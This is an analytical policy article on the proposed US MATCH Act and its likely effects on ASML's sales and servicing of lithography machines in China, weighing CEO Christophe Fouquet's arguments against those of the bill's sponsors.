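Supporters want to attach the MATCH Act to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says Trump wants the defence spending, so he would have to sign almost anything attached to it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, gave a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass. That is an advocate's estimate and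 covers several bills, so the chance for the MATCH Act alone should be lower.

The Taiwanese report *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) says that on 5 December members of Congress were still trying to bring the combined bill to a final vote before the holiday recess. The White House had told European officials only that the initiative was Congress's.

### Fouquet's "generation gap"

Fouquet opposes the bill but accepts some export controls. He told the *Financial Times* in September that governments may limit some technologies for legitimate reasons, according to *阿斯麦公司总裁：对技术出口施加过度限制将使中国更加强大* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency 俄罗斯卫星通讯社. On 25 November he told Semafor, an American news site, that export controls are needed to protect very advanced technology. He does not object to the ban on EUV machines. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*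 (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV machine might be running in China despite the ban, which ASML denied.

Fouquet wants a "generation gap" below that level. ASML would keep selling older machines to China, so that Chinese factories stayed behind the leaders but still relied on Western equipment. He told Semafor that ASML had held close to 100% of the Chinese market for nearly 30 years.

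Fouquet said in the same interview that controls should not take away all hope, because a country that expects to lose access altogether would put two or three times the effort into its own machines. In May he had compared this situation to being stranded in a desert without food. "How long does it take you to make your own garden?" he asked Reuters, in a passage quoted by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. "It's a matter of survival."

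Fouquet also warned of harm to the West, saying in the *Financial Times* interview that despair gives people a great appetite for speeding up their own development and that they could eventually become strong competitors. Ананьева (2026) gives the same account in *Глава самой дорогой компании ЕС*.

Dassen, the finance chief, made a narrower version of the claim in October. He told reporters after the third-quarter results that passing the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Fouquet spoke about demand on that day's earnings call, saying that Chinese investment in chip production remained strong and that new factories there should support sales in 2027 and beyond.

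### Older machines and Huawei's AI chips

Limiting China to older lithography machines serves Western security only if those machines cannot make advanced chips. Reed Albergotti, who interviewed Fouquet for Semafor, objected that the older machines help Huawei make AI chips. Fouquet replied that making them this way takes extra steps and gives lower yields.

The reply is correct, but it helps the sponsors at least as much as it helps him. A factory's output of working chips depends roughly on three things:

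working chips ∝ number of machines × yield ÷ exposures per wafer

If a critical layer needs two exposures instead of one, and half as many of the finished chips work, the factory needs four times as much machine time on that layer for each working chip. As long as ASML sells the machines, the factory can overcome the penalty Fouquet describes by buying four times as many. A ban on further sales would instead limit how many chips the factory could make, which is what the sponsors want.

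Licensing by factory is already supposed to keep a machine licensed for car chips from printing AI processors. Whether it does depends on how well the Dutch government can predict what a factory will make, and for how long. That uncertainty is the strongest reason for a countrywide ban, and Fouquet does not really address it in his argument.

Fouquet is more convincing about how far the machines China can buy lag behind the newest ones. HardverFokusz (2026), a Hungarian technology site, reports that practically all the systems ASML has launched since 2013 are now off limits to China, and that eight generations of lithography have followed since. The first claim is too sweeping because it ignores dry machines, but the immersion machines China can buy are certainly old. However, the gap in chips has been much smaller than the gap in machines.

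### Whether a cutoff speeds up Chinese rivals

China was trying to build its own lithography machines long before export curbs stopped it from buying them abroad. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, the best-known Chinese maker, was founded in 2002, and Beijing made chipmaking equipment a national research priority in its 2006 science plan. The EUV export licence did not lapse until 2019. The curbs may still have sped up China's effort.

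There are some signs that the restrictions sped up China's work on its own lithography machines. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Chinese-made immersion machine. In December, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip, which the government was aiming for in 2028. Both projects advanced after the restrictions, but Beijing was spending heavily on chips anyway and might have reached the same point by 2025 without them.

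China's EUV prototype is awkward for Fouquet's argument. China built it while ASML was still selling billions' worth of immersion machines there, so withholding only the most advanced technology, which he supports, was enough to provoke a large effort to develop it. Keeping China a generation behind leaves that incentive in place. If he is right that denial creates rivals, the controls he accepts are partly to blame.

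His case is better for immersion machines, and it depends on customers more than on government money. Engineers improve a new lithography machine by running it in a real factory and finding out what breaks. SMIC has had little reason to put up with an inferior Chinese machine while it could buy one from ASML, and ASML's near-total market share suggests that Chinese chipmakers mostly chose not to. A complete cutoff would make those chipmakers dependent on Chinese toolmakers, who could then improve their machines in the chipmakers' factories. This seems the most plausible way for the MATCH Act to speed up a rival, even without extra spending by Beijing.

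The sponsors' answer is to cut off the rivals' supplies too. Both versions state that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from US or allied components, and the House text lists possible chokepoints such as light sources, optics and lasers. If Chinese machines still need such imports, the bill could slow Chinese toolmakers down while also giving them customers. Neither Fouquet nor the sponsors have published an estimate of which effect would be larger.

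Fouquet said in 2024 that China was ten years behind in chip technology, and DIGITIMES Asia's *ASML CEO signals US advantage as China faces 10~15 year gap* later put the gap at ten to 15 years. A longer gap makes a cutoff more attractive to someone who mainly cares about AI chips in the next few years. The House text would expire five years after becoming law. A member of Congress could vote for it even if they believed everything Fouquet says about competitors in the 2030s.

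### Stockpiles and ASML's own interest

Chinese buyers have already responded to the threat of a cutoff by buying more from ASML. HardverFokusz puts their purchases of DUV machines in 2024 and 2025 at about $13 billion, and their stock at more than 300 systems. These figures are rough, and the article misdates Fouquet's interview by two years, but the scale is believable because ASML's machine sales to China were probably about €8 billion in 2025 alone. Some of these machines will be in use rather than in storage.

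A large stock weakens the case for a sales ban, because Chinese factories could go on expanding for some time without new deliveries. They could also buy more during the months set aside for diplomacy. The bill's drafters anticipated this, so the agencies would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling before they could extend the deadline. The risk of stockpiling is probably also one reason the bill would restrict servicing.

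ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, and JPMorgan estimated that the proposed controls could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%, according to 葉's report. If China still provided a fifth of sales in 2028, a 10% cut would mean losing about half the Chinese business, or losing more of it and selling some of the machines elsewhere.

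The policy Fouquet recommends would let ASML keep selling roughly what it sells now, which is a reason to ask for better evidence than an analogy about a desert. His warning could still be sincere, since a Chinese toolmaker that learned to build good immersion machines would take ASML's customers first. That rival would matter to Washington mainly if it let China make more advanced chips than it could with the machines ASML sells it today.

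## Servicing and spare parts for machines already in China

A ban on new sales would not remove the immersion machines that Chinese factories already own. There are about 350 of them, worth more than $25 billion, according to *Lithography War* by @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous author who claims 30 years of experience in lithography. How long the machines stay useful depends on maintenance, which ASML still provides. US officials have wanted the Dutch to restrict that maintenance since 2024, and the MATCH Act would ban much of it.

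### What servicing involves

Some servicing involves replacing parts that wear out. The light source of an immersion machine is a gas laser. Each pulse slightly erodes the laser's electrodes and contaminates its gas, so engineers refill the gas regularly and replace the laser chamber after tens of billions of pulses. Ultraviolet light also slowly damages the optics, and the seals and pumps that hold the water under the lens wear out.

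The machine also needs constant calibration, because small changes in temperature, pressure and wear shift where it places its patterns. Engineers print test patterns, measure the errors, and adjust the lens and the wafer stage (the moving table that carries the wafer) to cancel them. Without calibration, the overlay error grows. If it rose from 2 nm to 5 nm, the machine could probably still make many ordinary chips, but it would be nearly useless for the multi-patterning that 7 nm chips need.

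ASML also supplies software updates, which fix faults and can raise a machine's output, and it keeps engineers at or near its customers' factories. Fast repairs are important because every layer of every chip goes through lithography, so one broken machine can hold up the whole line.

A supplier that services a factory's machines learns how hard the factory runs them, how accurate they are, which parts fail, and whether anyone has modified them. According to @lithos_graphein, the machines also generate data that the factories cannot see and that ASML uses to improve its designs.

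### The Dutch licences

In April 2024, the Biden administration was reportedly urging the Dutch government to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese customers had bought before the Dutch controls took full effect that January. According to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024), Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, was about to visit the Netherlands with a delegation. Servicing was the main way Western governments could still control those machines. Peter Wennink, in his last weeks as ASML's chief executive, told investors he saw no reason the company could not keep servicing its machines in China.

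Bloomberg reported in late August that the Dutch government would probably let some of ASML's licences for servicing and spare parts in China lapse at the end of the year. On 10 September, four days after announcing the licence requirement for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, the government clarified that ASML also needed a licence to send parts and software for machines under export control. It added that it planned no new limits on servicing. ASML declined to comment.

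The clarification made the September change more important than ASML's phrase "technical change" had suggested. A Chinese factory that had bought an NXT:1980i years earlier, when no government required a licence, now depended on Dutch permission for spare parts. The Dutch government could therefore put pressure on that factory by refusing applications, without passing another rule.

It does not seem to have done so on any large scale. ASML does not appear to have announced any loss of service licences in 2025, and its 2024 annual report mentioned plans for a repair centre in Beijing. Van Gerven (2026) wrote in April 2026, in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, that the Dutch, unlike the Americans, still allowed servicing. The government must have renewed or replaced enough of the licences for the work to continue, though it may have refused some.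 But Bloomberg reported in February 2025 that officials in the new Trump administration had raised the same demand with the Dutch and Japanese governments.

Fouquet does not appear to have commented publicly on servicing in 2024 or 2025. His "economically motivated" remark in September 2024 was about the restrictions in general.

### What the MATCH Act would forbid

*Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, calls the clause on servicing existing equipment the critical part of the bill. The House and Senate versions treat it differently.

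The Senate version goes further. Its lead sponsor's summary (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026) describes a ban on both selling and servicing the most essential tools anywhere in China, except at factories that US or allied companies control. The House sponsor's summary, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, describes a countrywide ban on sales only, and lists servicing and technical support among the restrictions on the five Chinese companies the bill names. Accordingly, the House text that went to the U.S. Congress in April calls for allies to require licences for servicing at "covered" facilities.

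For example, a Chinese maker of car chips that owns a few immersion machines and does not belong to any of the five companies could not buy another under either the House or the Senate version. Only the House version would let ASML keep repairing the company's existing machines.

AllMind's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* lists installation, maintenance, remote updates and support as servicing, so ASML could not get round a ban by supporting the machines remotely. The House may have made its version of the bill milder since April. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* reports that revisions softened a provision on equipment inside the covered factories but kept everything else about those factories.

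The Dutch government objected to both this part of the bill and the sales ban, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026). The US administration may not wait for Congress to act. In August, TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026) cited a Dutch news report that the US was preparing to press the Dutch government for a near-total ban.

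### Fouquet's argument for staying

Fouquet made his case in November 2026 at a Semafor event, where he appeared with Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs. The fullest account is in Chinese, from 观察者网. Fouquet said that ASML knows the condition of its machines because it maintains them. If ASML left, he said, the machines would not necessarily stop, but the company would lose control of them. He guaranteed that somebody else would start servicing them under another brand as soon as ASML withdrew. He said this had already happened to some other toolmakers, and the factories were still running.

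He also argued that the existing controls were strict enough. He said they covered some ASML technology that was 10 to 12 years old, and that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had called the current arrangements basically sufficient.

Helberg does not seem to have directly answered the point about servicing. He accepted that the US must weigh market share against technical leadership, since very advanced technology that nobody uses does not achieve its aims. But he warned that gaining market share in one part of the AI industry can make the US lose its lead in another. For example, selling more AI chips abroad could help other countries build better language models.

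There is some tension in Fouquet's position. If another firm could take over servicing immediately and do it equally well, ASML's presence would give it very little control, and Chinese factories would have no reason to pay ASML for the work. They do pay, so ASML's service is presumably better than the alternatives, and they would be worse off without it.

Fouquet's argument works better if "control" mainly means information and deterrence. ASML can see what its machines are doing. Nothing physically prevents a Chinese factory today from letting a local toolmaker take one apart, but the factory would risk losing its service contract. A ban on servicing would remove that deterrent by ending the contract anyway.

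@lithos_graphein makes a stronger version of this argument, predicting that a ban would let Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese toolmaker, service all the machines and copy them part by part. Aishengna would also gain access to the machine data and learn how ASML improves its designs. That last step is less certain, because if the factories cannot read the data now, Aishengna would still have to get past ASML's software. But its engineers would have hundreds of machines to practise on and customers who badly needed them to succeed.

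It is also unclear how much ASML's information helps Western governments. Fouquet gave no example of ASML noticing a factory making forbidden chips and then reporting it or withdrawing its engineers. SMIC made 7 nm phone processors while ASML was allowed to service SMIC's machines. If the main benefit of staying is that ASML can see what happens in these factories, Fouquet would need to show that somebody acts on what it sees.

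### Whether the machines would stop

Supporters of the bill expect a much larger effect. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a Washington think tank that favours tough policies on China, argues that DUV machines need constant servicing from the engineers who build them. It says ending this servicing could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete "within a few years".

Some rough arithmetic shows what this would require. Suppose that Chinese factories received no parts from abroad and kept their machines going by dismantling a fixed share of them each year for spares:

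machines left = 350 × (1 − share dismantled each year)^years

If they dismantled one machine in ten each year, about 207 would be left after five years. To lose half within three years, they would have to dismantle about a fifth of them every year. These rates are only illustrations. Dismantling is also a better source of some parts than others. A circuit board from an old machine may be as good as new, but the laser chamber will be as worn as those in other machines.

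The factories could also choose which chips to give up. They could move machines that lost accuracy to simpler layers or older chips and keep the best ones on AI processors. A servicing ban would then hurt production of car and appliance chips first and AI chips last. Moving machines between companies would be difficult because somebody has to reinstall and calibrate them, but a company like SMIC makes both kinds of chip and could do much of the reshuffling internally.

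The best evidence for Fouquet's claim that other toolmakers' customers survived losing their American engineers is YMTC, which runs a large memory chip factory in China. In October 2022, new US rules barred American citizens, residents and companies from supporting advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence, and US toolmakers pulled their staff out of YMTC. Some industry analysts predicted that YMTC would have to leave the market for its main product, layered flash memory, by 2024. It reportedly cut about a tenth of its workforce in early 2023, but it kept producing, and by early 2025 it was selling a newer generation of chips with more layers.

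But YMTC's case is weaker evidence about lithography. Layered flash memory depends mostly on etching and deposition, where Chinese toolmakers already had products and could supply engineers who understood the work. In October 2022, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers, but its other employees could continue, so YMTC did not have to manage without its lithography supplier.

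Lithography machines are probably harder to keep running than most other equipment. They need lenses from Zeiss in Germany and lasers that few companies make, and a repair has to restore accuracy to within a couple of nanometres. 快科技, a Chinese technology site, names the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon among those that could repair DUV machines. But only Nikon makes immersion machines, and the MATCH Act would restrict Japanese companies too. Fouquet expects another brand to take over, and that brand would therefore most likely be Chinese.

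A Chinese successor looks more plausible than it did two years ago. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that Aishengna has led the start of mass production of Chinese immersion machines, with deliveries to major chipmakers planned for 2026. A company that can build such a machine should be able to repair many faults in someone else's, although ASML's parts and software differ from its own. 快科技's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) reports that Chinese factories are quickly setting up local maintenance. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that some had already improved older ASML machines using second-hand parts and help from outside engineering firms.

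The most likely result of a ban is therefore between the two forecasts. Chinese factories would keep most machines running, but with more breakdowns and poorer accuracy. The loss would be greatest in the first few years, before local engineers had learned the work. Fouquet's objection is more persuasive over a longer period, because those engineers would keep their new skills even if Congress later lifted the ban. While ASML still services the machines, the Dutch government can also threaten to stop the supply of parts in a crisis. It can carry out that threat only once, so a ban would leave it unable to make the threat in a later crisis.

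### The complaint about unequal rules

US toolmakers have complained that ASML and Tokyo Electron can support Chinese factories that American companies have had to leave. Sen. Kim's office says the bill would remedy this by applying controls "uniformly" to US and allied companies.

The complaint is reasonable where the companies compete. A Chinese factory choosing between an American etcher and a Japanese one will prefer the supplier whose engineers can come when the machine breaks, so an American company can lose the sale as well as the service contract because of the US rule. That does not apply to immersion lithography, where ASML has no American competitor. ASML's engineers may help American toolmakers, since a factory with working lithography machines needs more of the other equipment that US companies are still allowed to sell it.

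### What servicing is worth to ASML

ASML had about €6.5 billion in worldwide sales in 2024 from maintenance and upgrades for its installed base, the machines already with customers. That was about 23% of its total sales of €28.3 billion. ASML does not publish a separate figure for China. If China accounted for a fifth of the €6.5 billion, which is only a guess, that would be €1.3 billion, or less than 5% of ASML's total sales that year.

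The closest published estimate combines servicing with machine sales. According to AllMind, Bank of America calculated that losing both immersion machines and services in China would cut ASML's revenue by about 14% to 15% and its operating profit by 16% to 17%, before counting any machines it could sell elsewhere. The larger fall in profit means this business earns better margins than ASML's average. The estimate assumed that China provided about 29% of sales, but The Straits Times puts the share at about 16% for the first half of 2026. If the loss shrank in proportion, it would be about 8% of revenue.

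ASML therefore probably has less money at stake in servicing than in new machines, which makes Fouquet's argument about servicing a little easier to trust than his case for continued sales. But service income is steadier than machine sales, and a factory that relies on ASML's engineers is more likely to buy its next machine from ASML.
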